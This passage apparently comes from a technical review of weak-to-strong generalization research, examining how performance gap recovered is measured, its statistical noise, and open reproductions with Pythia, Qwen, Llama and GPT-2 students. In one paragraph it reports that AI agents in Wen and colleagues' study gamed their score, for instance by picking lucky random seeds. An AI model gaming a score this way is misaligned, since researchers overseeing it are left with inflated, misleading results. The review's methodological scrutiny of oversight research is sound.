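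Variation between runs isn't always this large. On Amazon reviews from the same source as the supervisor's training data, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy under naive finetuning had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points. Because the gap was 1.7 points, this adds only about 2 percentage points of error to PGR. Under the auxiliary confidence loss, the standard deviation was 0.18 points, which adds about 10. Three runs give only a rough estimate of either standard deviation.

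All of these repetitions start from the same pretrained models, but pretraining is random too. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A trend that uses one randomly chosen run at that size would have a one in five chance of ending on an outlier.

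Models that differed only in their seed also gave different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a balanced task with two options, they would disagree on a quarter of the items. Van der Wal and colleagues did not run weak-to-strong experiments, but if a student's gain depends on which mistakes it shares with its supervisor, PGR could vary between pretraining seeds even when accuracy hardly does. Few researchers can check this at larger sizes. *PolyPythias* mentions a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but says its creators have not released it.

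### Choices that can create or hide a trend

Researchers usually combine PGR across tasks by taking the mean or the median. A single task with a small gap can distort the mean. In one of Jeon and colleagues' comparisons, a student that scored 4.5 points below its supervisor had a PGR of −263%, because the gap was only 1.7 points. If three other tasks each had a PGR of 50%, the mean of all four would be −28%, while the median would still be 50%.

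The median PGR can rise even when PGR falls on most tasks. Suppose that on three tasks, a small student has PGRs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a larger student has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. PGR falls on two of the three tasks, and the mean falls from 0.47 to 0.33, but the median rises from 0.3 to 0.4. OpenAI's median trend for language tasks could therefore differ from the trend on most of the datasets.

The choice of tasks to exclude also affects the recovered share. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all the models had near-perfect scores, which left no gap to recover. This is reasonable for a single pair of models. In a study of size, however, a rule that depends on the gap will remove more tasks for small students than for large ones, so their results will cover different tasks.

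The plotting code that Burns and colleagues released applies such a rule by leaving out any pair whose ceiling is not above the weak score. If the true gap is 0.02 and both scores come from separate sets of 1,000 items, the measured gap will be zero or negative about one time in six. The rule removes those cases but keeps the ones where the measured gap is barely positive and PGR can take almost any value. The latest version of the code also uses each model's average accuracy over seeds as the weak score. This reduces noise, but it gives too high a PGR to a student that learned from an unusually good supervisor, because the code compares that student with an average supervisor.

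Switching from accuracy to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as EleutherAI did, can change the trend for the same models. AUC ignores errors that come from a badly placed cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", and it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Suppose each model's scores for correct and incorrect items follow two bell curves of equal width, and the supervisor has an accuracy of 0.60. A small student has an accuracy of 0.65 with a ceiling of 0.70, and a large one has 0.75 with a ceiling of 0.90. PGR is 0.50 for both students when measured by accuracy, but when measured by AUC it rises from 0.51 for the small student to 0.58 for the large one. A trend of a few points may therefore come entirely from the choice of score.

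The rule for when to stop training affects large and small students differently. On OpenAI's language tasks, choosing the stopping point with correct labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than choosing it with weak labels. The difference was 15 points for students much larger than their supervisor, while students close in size to their supervisor usually kept improving throughout training. Stopping based on correct labels will therefore make PGR rise more steeply with size, and training every student to the end may hide a rise. With the confidence loss, the difference for large students was only about 5 points, so comparisons between training methods also depend on the stopping rule.

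Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set also overstates accuracy, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Burns and colleagues mention this effect in a footnote. With ten checkpoints, independent errors and 1,000 test items, the expected overstatement is about 0.022, which adds 0.45 to PGR when the gap is 0.05 and 0.11 when it is 0.20. The real effect is smaller because scores from neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent. It inflates PGR most for students with small gaps, which counteracts the steeper rise that stopping on correct labels produces.

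Learning rates are harder to standardise. EleutherAI used a rate of 0.0005 for its weak model and 0.00008 for its strong one. A single rate for every size may suit some models better than others, but choosing a different rate for each size means that the rate changes along with size. A rate too high for the largest model could lower its ceiling and raise its PGR. It could also make the student fit the weak labels faster and copy more of their errors, which would lower PGR. The fairest approach is to tune every size with the same procedure and budget, and to report whether the trend holds at nearby rates.

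### A minimum design for detecting the trend

An experiment on the student-size trend would need at least the following.

- **Supervision.** Every student trains on the same saved weak labels. The researchers repeat the experiment with at least three supervisor runs, using each run for all student sizes.
- **Students.** There are at least four sizes from one model family, all clearly larger than the supervisor. The default list in OpenAI's plotting code combines four GPT-2 models with three Qwen models, so the step from one group to the other changes the family as well as the size.
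- **Repeated training.** Each student and each ceiling model has at least three finetuning seeds. Up to 410 million parameters, the PolyPythias models make it possible to vary the pretraining seed too. At larger sizes, where each model usually comes from a single pretraining run, more sizes are the best substitute.
- **Tuning and stopping.** Students use only weak labels for these choices. Ceiling models use correct labels but have the same amount of data and the same tuning budget.
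- **Tasks.** The researchers choose the tasks in advance and keep the same ones for every size. The smallest student should have a gap of at least 0.10, and preferably 0.20.
- **Reporting.** All models answer the same test items, and the results include the weak, student and ceiling scores for each task as well as PGR.

Plotting each student's gain over the supervisor against the gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling also helps, because it avoids dividing by small gaps, so a student with almost nothing to recover can't dominate the result. The points lie on a straight line through zero if PGR is constant, and curve upwards if PGR rises with the gap.

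Researchers can test the trend by estimating the change in PGR with size separately for each task and checking whether the average change is above zero. They should choose the statistical test beforehand, because the p-value can depend heavily on which test they use. In EleutherAI's comparison, the confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. A paired t-test on the size of the differences gave a p-value of 0.135, and a test based on their ranks gave 0.079. Counting only wins and losses would give about 0.013, but that leaves out how large the losses were.

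The number of tasks needed to detect a trend in PGR depends on how much the trend varies between tasks. Suppose PGR truly rises by 0.10 from the smallest to the largest student, with gaps of 0.20, PGRs near 0.5 and 1,000 test items per task. If test-set noise were the only source of variation, about 12 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. If the true change also varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.20, more than 40 tasks would be needed. Under these assumptions, a study with 22 datasets could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.14 or more.

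## Open reproductions that do not vary student size

Much of the open work on weak-to-strong generalization uses a single student, or a few students of nearly the same size. These experiments can test whether PGR is above zero on models that anyone can download and what besides size affects it, but they cannot show whether PGR rises with student size.

### One pair of models on 25 datasets

EleutherAI used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B. Unlike OpenAI's models, these come from different families, so the study also tests whether the effect holds across families. The researchers took OpenAI's 22 language datasets, split SciQ into two versions (with and without a supporting passage for each question) and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. They finetuned both models with LoRA for three passes through the data.

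PGR was positive on 21 of the 25 datasets. The other four, three about ethics and the science quiz OpenBookQA, had no gap to recover. If PGR were equally likely to be positive or negative on each dataset, the chance of 21 positive results out of 21 would be about one in two million. The datasets are not fully independent, since two of them are versions of SciQ, but this is still strong evidence that students can outperform their supervisors outside OpenAI's models.

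The study's default loss included the auxiliary confidence term with a weight of 0.5, so its main result is not quite a test of naive finetuning. The difference was probably small, since the confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets but the improvement was not statistically significant. Both significance tests were also one-sided, testing only for an improvement, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. OpenAI's results would also predict a weak effect for a student of this size, since the confidence loss helped mainly the largest students.

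EleutherAI then tried to improve its results with the same pair of models. In one experiment, the trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama 3 learned from the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, these labels contain fewer errors than the supervisor's, and even a copy that imitated them perfectly would do as well as the first student. Two rounds of relabeling did not consistently improve results. The researchers expect that after many rounds the labels would drift towards whatever rule is most salient to the student, even if it is unrelated to the task.

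Two other loss functions did no better. One replaced the student's hard answers in the confidence term with its probabilities, which in effect penalizes uncertain predictions. The other trained the student only on examples where it was still unsure.

The remaining experiments used probes trained to predict the weak labels from the activations in Llama 3's middle layer. A heavily regularized probe should pick up whatever is most salient in those activations, which might be the truth rather than the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers used the probes to answer the test questions directly, to relabel the student's training data, or to remove the tenth of the training examples where probe and weak label disagreed most. The probes did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. PGR was extremely low on some datasets, though the probes occasionally beat the student on others.

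EleutherAI warns that these negative results may not hold for larger models, citing the confidence loss as a method that seems to become much more effective with size. The positive result may not hold for larger models either, since it covers only one student size.

### PGR can change widely at a fixed size

None of EleutherAI's changes helped consistently, so it suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already be close to eliciting everything the student knows about these tasks. Wen and colleagues found a large improvement with another fixed pair, in which Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best, while their AI agents reached 0.97 in five days.

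One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, resembles the filter that failed for EleutherAI. Both use a probe and nearest neighbours in the student's activations to find weak labels that fit the student's representation of the data. But the agents' method discards half of the examples instead of a tenth, and it prefers examples with many close neighbours and moderately uncertain labels. The tasks and models differ too, so it isn't clear which change explains the better result. Still, the failure of one filter on one pair of models is not much evidence against filtering in general.

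The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents gamed the score in several ways, including by selecting lucky random seeds. The best method did carry over to separate mathematics and coding datasets. The researchers also tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect they failed to extract a usable signal from the base model, so this trial is also weak evidence about size.

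Comparing PGRs from separate studies can't establish a size trend, because PGR ranges from 0.23 to 0.97 for the same two models. If one group reports a PGR for a 4-billion-parameter student and another for an 8-billion-parameter student, the difference in methods alone could make PGR appear to rise or fall with size.

### A single run of OpenAI's code

The code that Burns and colleagues released can run a small version of the experiment on one rented graphics card. A public walkthrough for beginners gives the results of one such run, with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million).

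| Model | Source of its training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Correct labels | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Correct labels | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.652 |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | 0.655 |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Medium | 0.689 |

With GPT-2 as the supervisor and GPT-2 Medium as the student, PGR is

(0.655 − 0.650) / (0.699 − 0.650) = 0.005 / 0.049 ≈ 0.10.

The student gains five correct answers per thousand, so with accuracies rounded to three decimals, PGR could be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12.

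The two runs in which a model learned from another copy of itself give a rough idea of the noise. One would expect little change in these runs, but accuracy rose by 0.002 for GPT-2 and fell by 0.010 for GPT-2 Medium. That fall is twice the gain that PGR is supposed to measure. PGR would have been 0.31 if the weak-to-strong student had scored 0.010 higher, and −0.10 if it had scored 0.010 lower.

The choice of test items adds more uncertainty. One standard error in the student's score moves PGR by about 0.31 with 1,000 items and about 0.10 with 10,000, and even the smaller shift is as large as the PGR the run measured. The run is therefore compatible with no effect, and also with a PGR as high as OpenAI reported for many of its language results.

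More seeds would make the result more precise, but there would still be only one student larger than its supervisor. GPT-2 also comes in two larger sizes, and training those on the same saved labels would be a first, small test of the trend with model size.

### Students gain more from supervisors with different errors

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* covers more pairs, with four supervisors of about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. The researchers trained all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using EleutherAI's code, LoRA and the confidence loss. They wanted to know whether a student gains more when its supervisor makes different mistakes than it does.

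They measured this with a similarity score called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Suppose two models each choose between two options at random, according to their own probabilities. If they give the correct option probabilities p₁ and p₂, they will agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA compares A with the agreement E expected from two independent models. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, then for questions with two options

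E = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Their mistakes overlap more than that if the value is positive, and less if it is negative.

For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student on 60%, and both are fully confident in every answer, E is 0.54. If they agree on 77% of questions, CAPA is 0.23 / 0.46 = 0.5, and at least one of them is right on 76.5% of questions. If they agree on 54%, CAPA is 0, and at least one of them is right on 88%. The second pair has much more knowledge to combine, even though the individual accuracies are the same.

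The researchers measured CAPA before weak-to-strong training and found a correlation of −0.85 with the student's later gain, so students gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation fell to −0.35. Based on the squared correlations, similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains, but only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained. Similarity is a useful predictor, but much of its apparent strength comes from its correlation with the accuracy difference.

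This is partly because gain is defined as the student's final accuracy minus its accuracy before it saw any weak labels, when only a classifier on top of the model had been trained. On average, the students started at 75.1%. Their supervisors were 4.1 points above that, the trained students 7.4 points and the ceiling models 11.2 points. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have gained 4.1 points with a PGR of 0, so more than half of the average gain requires no weak-to-strong generalization. PGR calculated from these averages is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46.

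The ceiling may be too low. A student that combined everything its supervisor and its ceiling model get right would score 14.1 points above its starting accuracy. Measured against that higher ceiling, the same students would have a PGR of only 0.33.

To see where the gains came from, the researchers looked separately at test items that only the ceiling model got right and items that only the supervisor got right. A correct answer on the first kind suggests that training elicited something the student already knew, while a correct answer on the second suggests that the student learned it from the supervisor. The table gives each student's average over the four supervisors.

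| Student | Accuracy where only the ceiling model is right | Accuracy where only the supervisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 47% |

When the supervisor and the ceiling model were both wrong, students were correct about 12% of the time. This is close to the share of predictions that change when a model trains on a different random half of the data, so most of it is probably chance. The 38% to 47% in the last column is well above that, which suggests that students learn some new knowledge from their supervisors as well as drawing on what they already know.

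Students with more parameters seem to follow their supervisors more closely, the opposite of what OpenAI found, but size may not be the reason. The largest student has less than 1.4 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each comes from a different developer with its own pretraining data, which could also explain the order. CAPA can't be used to isolate the effect of size either, because it depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models. It helps explain why some tasks show larger gains than others, but these results can't show how it changes as a student grows.

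The researchers also dropped three weaker supervisors because training on their labels made students less accurate on some tasks. These supervisors were less accurate than the students were before training. If a student starts at 80%, its supervisor is at 70%, and training leaves the student at 75%, the student has lost five points, but its PGR is positive because it still beats its supervisor. This situation should become more common as students improve under a fixed supervisor, so the excluded runs are among the most relevant to superalignment.

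Students can also perform worse than their supervisors. Jeon and colleagues found this on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, when the supervisor labeled data that differed from its training data. Students often outperform their supervisors on ordinary language tasks, but this isn't guaranteed.

### A student copies the errors it can represent

Whereas CAPA compares the models' answers, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares their internal features. In the paper's theory, pretraining gives a model a fixed set of features, and finetuning learns a linear function of them. The principal representation consists of the features that look much the same in the training sample as in the wider population. A model can use its other features to memorise training labels, but doing so has almost no effect on its predictions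 for new examples.

For n training examples, let K be the matrix of inner products between the examples' principal representations. Let β stand for the total amount of regularization and I for the identity matrix. The matrix

P = (K/n) · (K/n + βI)⁻¹

describes which patterns of labels the model can express. It multiplies a pattern of strength λ in K/n by λ / (λ + β), so strong patterns pass through almost unchanged and weak ones nearly disappear. With P_w for the supervisor, P_s for the student and y for the list of correct labels, the main theorem is that

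mean squared difference between student and ceiling ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

The supervisor's errors come from (I − P_w)y, the part of the correct labels that it can't express. Multiplying by P_s keeps the part of those errors that the student can express, which is the only part the student copies.

Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a supervisor that has one useful feature, √0.6 · y + √0.4 · z, where y is the correct label and z is unrelated noise, both with variance 1. The supervisor's best prediction of y is 0.6y + √0.24 · z. Its error is 0.4y − √0.24 · z, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a useful feature for y but none for z, so it copies only the 0.4y part of the error, leaving a mean squared error of 0.16. The ceiling's error is close to zero, so PGR calculated from errors is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. If the student also had a useful feature for z, it could copy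 the whole error and its PGR would be 0.

In this example, the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, without early stopping, and still outperforms its supervisor on new data. This differs from the account in which the student outperforms the supervisor only because training ends before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. The example is consistent with OpenAI's experiment with linear classifiers, where a student with access to all of its supervisor's features gained little.

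The formula requires correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. The researchers instead used the operator norm of P_s(I − P_w), the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any list of labels. The norm measures the worst case over all possible tasks and can be computed from only the inputs and the two models' features. A lower value should mean a smaller error for the student.

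They tested this predictor in three settings, each with a single student.

- **Molecules.** A model called MolBERT learned to predict chemical properties from the labels of 150 small transformers.
- **Text embeddings.** NV-Embed-v2, a model that turns text into vectors, learned two moral judgement tasks from 22 other embedding models.
- **Language models.** Qwen-7B learned SciQ, Amazon review sentiment and a commonsense reading task called Cosmos QA from 28 smaller language models, with full finetuning and OpenAI's code.

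The predictor's ranking of the supervisors correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings. The language model setting departs furthest from the theory because full finetuning changes the features, so the researchers used the pretrained models' activations as a stand-in. They tried 98 combinations of predictor settings on each dataset and reported the best one, which inflates the headline correlations. But even the worst combinations gave a correlation of around 0.6, so the relationship doesn't depend on picking the best settings.

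The supervisor's size was a much poorer guide to the student's error than the predictor was. Among the smaller language models, the number of activations in the supervisor had little relation to that error, while the predictor still tracked it. In the molecular setting, some supervisors of width 64 produced better students than others of width 128, probably because they had more pretraining.

These comparisons vary the supervisor's size and hold the student fixed. They also use the student's error rather than its PGR, and the two measures can rank supervisors differently. Suppose the ceiling accuracy is 0.90, a supervisor at 0.60 produces a student at 0.72, and a supervisor at 0.70 produces one at 0.76. The second student makes fewer errors but has a lower PGR (0.30 versus 0.40).

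In principle, the predictor could also compare students, since it needs no labels and P_s can come from any model. But the student's P has its own regularization setting. With one student, the researchers could choose that setting to fit the results, but predictions about larger students would need a rule for choosing it in advance.

### Overlap may matter more than size

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for tasks that both models can solve well with enough data. With enough training data, PGR is at least 1 minus a term proportional to d / d_w, where d_w is the number of independent directions in the supervisor's features and d is the amount of overlap between those directions and the student's. Noise in the supervisor's labels passes to the student in the directions they share but mostly averages out in the others. In an experiment on predicting people's ages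 from photographs, PGR was higher when the overlap was smaller.

These results suggest that the errors a supervisor and student share may matter more than the difference in their sizes. If so, two students of the same size could have very different PGRs under the same supervisor, and a larger student would have a higher PGR only if it shared fewer of the supervisor's errors relative to what it could achieve. The evidence is mostly correlational, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* notes that proving a causal effect would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

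How overlap changes with student size is a separate question. In OpenAI's model family, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 open models, each with others of roughly the same accuracy, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This finding does not directly apply to weak-to-strong training, because the models being compared improved together, whereas a weak-to-strong supervisor stays weak while the student grows.

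## Open experiments that vary student size

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining several weak supervisors into one. It tests this on all 15 possible pairs of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The baseline uses a single supervisor and naive finetuning, so it also provides a detailed open test of the student-size trend, with several student sizes under the same supervisor.

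The experiments used two multiple-choice datasets. QuaRTz questions are about how a change in one quantity affects another and have two options, so guessing scores 50%. ARC consists of school science questions, usually with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The supervisor trained on correct answers to half of the questions and then wrote answers to the other half. The option closest to each written answer became the label. Every student trained on these labels for five passes with the same learning rate. At test time, a model's answer counted as correct if the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the others.

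### Pythia students on QuaRTz

The table gives average accuracies over three runs for two of the supervisors, with the PGR that follows from them.

| Supervisor | Student | Weak accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 160M | 50.2% | 51.1% | 50.8% | No usable gap |
| 70M | 410M | 50.2% | 50.7% | 59.2% | 5% |
| 70M | 1B | 50.2% | 50.9% | 63.4% | 5% |
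| 70M | 1.4B | 49.9% | 50.2% | 68.8% | 2% |
| 70M | 2.8B | 49.4% | 50.2% | 73.4% | 3% |
| 410M | 1B | 59.3% | 56.2% | 63.4% | −75% |
| 410M | 1.4B | 59.7% | 56.3% | 68.8% | −36% |
| 410M | 2.8B | 58.3% | 55.7% | 73.4% | −17% |

Under the 70M supervisor, PGR is close to zero at every student size and perhaps slightly lower for the largest students. This is not good evidence against the growth claim, because the supervisor performed at chance, getting about half of the questions right both on the test and in the set it labeled for the students. Such labels contain no information about which option is correct, so a student of any size would stay near 50%. The same is true of the 160M supervisor, which scored about 51% and whose four students had PGRs between −2% and 0%.

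One would also expect this slight decline from noise. The gap between supervisor and ceiling grows from 9 points for the 410M student to 24 points for the 2.8B student. If every student scored half a point above the supervisor by chance, PGR would be 6% for the 410M student and 2% for the 2.8B student.

Agrawal and colleagues also list the results of one run separately. In that run, accuracy under the 70M supervisor falls as the students get larger, from 0.508 for the two smallest to 0.505, 0.503 and 0.500 for the others. Nearly all the single-run accuracies they list correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 784, the size of the QuaRTz test set, so the five students got 398, 398, 396, 394 and 392 questions right. The total decline of six questions is less than half the standard error of each score, which is 14 questions.

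### Negative PGR that rises with size

The 410M supervisor is more useful, with an accuracy of about 59%. Under this supervisor, PGR rises from −75% to −17% as the student grows, but all three students did worse than their supervisor, by 3.1, 3.3 and 2.6 points, so they recovered none of the gap. PGR rose mainly because the gap grew from 4 to 15 points. A fixed shortfall of 3 points would have produced PGRs of −74%, −33% and −20%, close to the actual values.

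When PGR is negative, a higher ceiling moves it towards zero even if the student does no better. A rise in PGR from below zero is therefore weak evidence that larger students make better use of their supervision, and in this case accuracy was flat.

The direction of the trend also depends on which supervisor score goes into the formula. The supervisor was right on only about 56% of the questions it labeled, 3 or 4 points lower than its accuracy on the test questions. If label accuracy replaces test accuracy, PGR falls from 9% to 5% to −1% as the student gets larger. Test accuracy is the right choice because the student and the ceiling model were also scored on the test questions. But a trend that reverses with this substitution isn't strong evidence in either direction.

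In the separate run, the three students scored 0.551, 0.582 and 0.560, with the middle size scoring highest. That peak disappears in the averages over three runs, where the 1B and 1.4B students are within 0.2 points of each other.

The supervisor may also have changed between rows. Its average accuracy is 59.3% in the smallest student's row, 59.7% in the next and 58.3% in the largest student's, which suggests that the three students didn't all learn from the same saved labels. A difference of one point is a quarter of the 1B student's gap, though it matters little for the 2.8B student.

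### A rise on harder questions

In a second version of the experiment, the supervisor trained on easy questions and labeled hard ones, and the test questions were also hard. Agrawal and colleagues rated difficulty by training Pythia 160M on part of the data and checking which of the remaining questions it got wrong.

On hard QuaRTz questions, the 1.4B and 2.8B students did better than a 410M supervisor, while the 1B student did slightly worse.

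| Student | Weak accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 51.1% | 50.7% | 55.9% | −7% |
| 1.4B | 51.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 18% |
| 2.8B | 51.0% | 54.5% | 70.2% | 18% |

This is the clearest rise in the Pythia results. The largest student's accuracy is nearly 4 points above the smallest one's, a gap several times the variation between runs. The 2.8B student scored 48.9% on the same kind of question when trained on the 70M supervisor's uninformative labels, so it must have learned something from the better labels.

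The trend in PGR is less certain than the trend in accuracy. Because the 1B student has a gap of only 5 points, variation between runs gives its PGR a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The rise from −7% to 18% is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. PGR doesn't rise between the 1.4B and 2.8B students. The supervisor is also only about a point better than guessing on the test, although 53% of its labels were correct.

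With a 1B supervisor, PGR was 19% for the 1.4B student and 21% for the 2.8B student, which is also compatible with PGR staying constant as student size increases.

### High PGR from uninformative labels

On ARC, PGR is much higher and doesn't change consistently with student size. The values below are for the version with a random split.

| Student | 70M supervisor | 160M supervisor | 410M supervisor |
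|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 59% | 67% | – |
| 1B | 52% | 58% | 34% |
| 1.4B | 66% | 79% | 49% |
| 2.8B | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The 70M supervisor was right on 24% to 26% of the questions it labeled, which is what guessing would achieve. The students can't have learned which answers are correct from these labels, so a PGR of around 60% doesn't count as the success it normally would.

The supervisor also made little difference to the students' scores. Across supervisors from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the 2.8B student scored 30.9%, 31.0%, 31.2%, 32.1% and 32.4%. Supervisor accuracy rose by almost 9 points over the same range, and student accuracy by 1.5.

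The most likely explanation is that the students had already learned some of the answers in pretraining. A pretrained model tends to assign a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one, so it can score above chance on ARC before any finetuning. If training on useless labels leaves most of this knowledge intact, the student will outperform its supervisor and PGR will be high. Both the effect and the ceiling would grow with student size, since larger models learn more science in pretraining.

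The student's accuracy before finetuning would be a simple control for separating this from weak-to-strong generalization. Agrawal and colleagues report that accuracy for a larger student, Qwen2.5-7B, but not in their detailed Pythia results. Another control would be to train each student on randomly chosen options, and if PGR stayed near 60%, the supervisor would have contributed nothing.

The hard version of ARC is even less informative. Most models scored below 25%, because the test questions were chosen as ones a small Pythia model tends to get wrong. With a 70M supervisor, every student except the largest had a ceiling below the supervisor's score, so those students had no gap to recover.

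### Combining several supervisors

*EnsemW2S* presents a method for improving the supervision, and this method might change the size trend. It adapts AdaBoost, an older technique that trains a series of weak classifiers, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

1. Finetune a copy of the weak model on correct answers.
2. Find the tokens (words or parts of words) in those answers that it predicts wrongly, and give them more weight.
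3. Finetune another copy on a sample of tokens drawn according to these weights, and repeat for up to five models.
4. To label a new question, average the models' predictions for each next token, giving more accurate models a larger say.

If ε is a model's weighted error and ε₀ is the error of the weak model before finetuning, its say in the average is

α = log((1 − ε) / ε) + log(ε₀ / (1 − ε₀)).

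This is positive whenever ε is smaller than ε₀. Ordinary AdaBoost requires an error below one half, which a small language model choosing among thousands of tokens may not achieve. The second term relaxes this requirement, so a model only has to improve on its starting point.

On the random split of QuaRTz, with 410M supervisors, the combined labels raised the accuracy of the 1B student by 0.2 points, the 1.4B student by 1.4 and the 2.8B student by 3.3. The gain grew with student size, but the 2.8B student also had four supervisors, while the smaller students had two. Even with the combined labels, the 2.8B student only matched its combined supervisor, at about 59%.

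Combining 70M supervisors left label accuracy at about 50%, yet the 410M student's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 52.4%. Better information about the correct answers can't explain that gain, so differences of one or two points in this setup can evidently have other causes. Most of the differences between Pythia students on the random split are no larger, which is a reason not to read much into them.

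### Two models of similar size with different ceilings

Agrawal and colleagues also ran OpenAI's released code on SciQ, with GPT-2 models of several sizes and Qwen-1.8B. PGR was lower for Qwen-1.8B than for GPT-2 XL, although the two are similar in size. Qwen's ceiling was much higher, which made the gap to recover larger.

They conclude that capability measures model strength better than parameter count does. This also means that a plot with both families, such as the default one in OpenAI's code, can show a fall in PGR at the last step that is unrelated to size.

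If capability is what matters, though, this comparison is slight evidence against the growth claim, because the more capable student had the lower PGR. Qwen also differs from GPT-2 in pretraining data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

### Qwen students with 7 and 14 billion parameters

Two students are too few to establish the shape of a trend, but some two-student comparisons use a supervisor that is clearly better than guessing, which the Pythia experiments mostly lack. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen-1.8B to supervise Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B on three classification tasks. In PAWS, the model judges whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, and in the justice task, it judges whether a claim about fairness is reasonable.

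| Task | Student | Weak accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 7B | 83.8% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 56% |
| SciQ | 14B | 83.8% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 49% |
| PAWS | 7B | 90.4% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 38% |
| PAWS | 14B | 90.4% | 92.6% | 95.4% | 45% |
| Justice | 7B | 71.3% | 75.8% | 83.1% | 38% |
| Justice | 14B | 71.3% | 77.5% | 86.1% | 42% |

With naive finetuning, PGR falls on SciQ and rises on the other two tasks, but none of the changes is large. On SciQ, a test set of 1,000 items would give the 7B student's accuracy a standard error of about one percentage point, enough to move its PGR by 17 percentage points. PGR is most reliable on the justice task because the gaps are widest there, and it rises by only 4 percentage points on that task.

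Shi and colleagues' own method keeps only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. It trains the student on those, has that student label the questions that were filtered out, and then trains a fresh copy of the student on both sets. The method raised PGR on SciQ to 66% for the 7B student and 61% for the 14B student, so PGR still fell with size. On PAWS, PGR rose with size at all four confidence thresholds they tried. On the justice task, it rose at three thresholds and fell slightly at the other.

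Jeon and colleagues found that, with naive finetuning, PGR rose with student size on Amazon reviews and stayed the same on medical questions.

### Mathematics with much larger students

The largest students in these studies have about 70 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues trained them on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. The supervisors were small chat models, and the students learned from their full step-by-step solutions.

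| Supervisor and student | Problems | Weak accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR, naive | PGR, own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% | 121% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 66% | 127% |

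Each family has only one student, so these results can't show a trend with size. The two pairs are almost the same size, yet their PGRs under naive finetuning on GSM8K differ by 44 points. A study that compared a small student from one family with a large student from another could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of scale.

PGRs above 100% mean that the student beat a copy of itself trained on correct solutions, so the ceiling was not the best these models could do. Part of the excess also comes from selection, because the 121% on GSM8K is the highest result from 24 combinations of filtering thresholds. When Shi and colleagues retested the DeepSeek models on about 5,000 MATH problems instead of 500, the best method's PGR fell from 127% to 107%.

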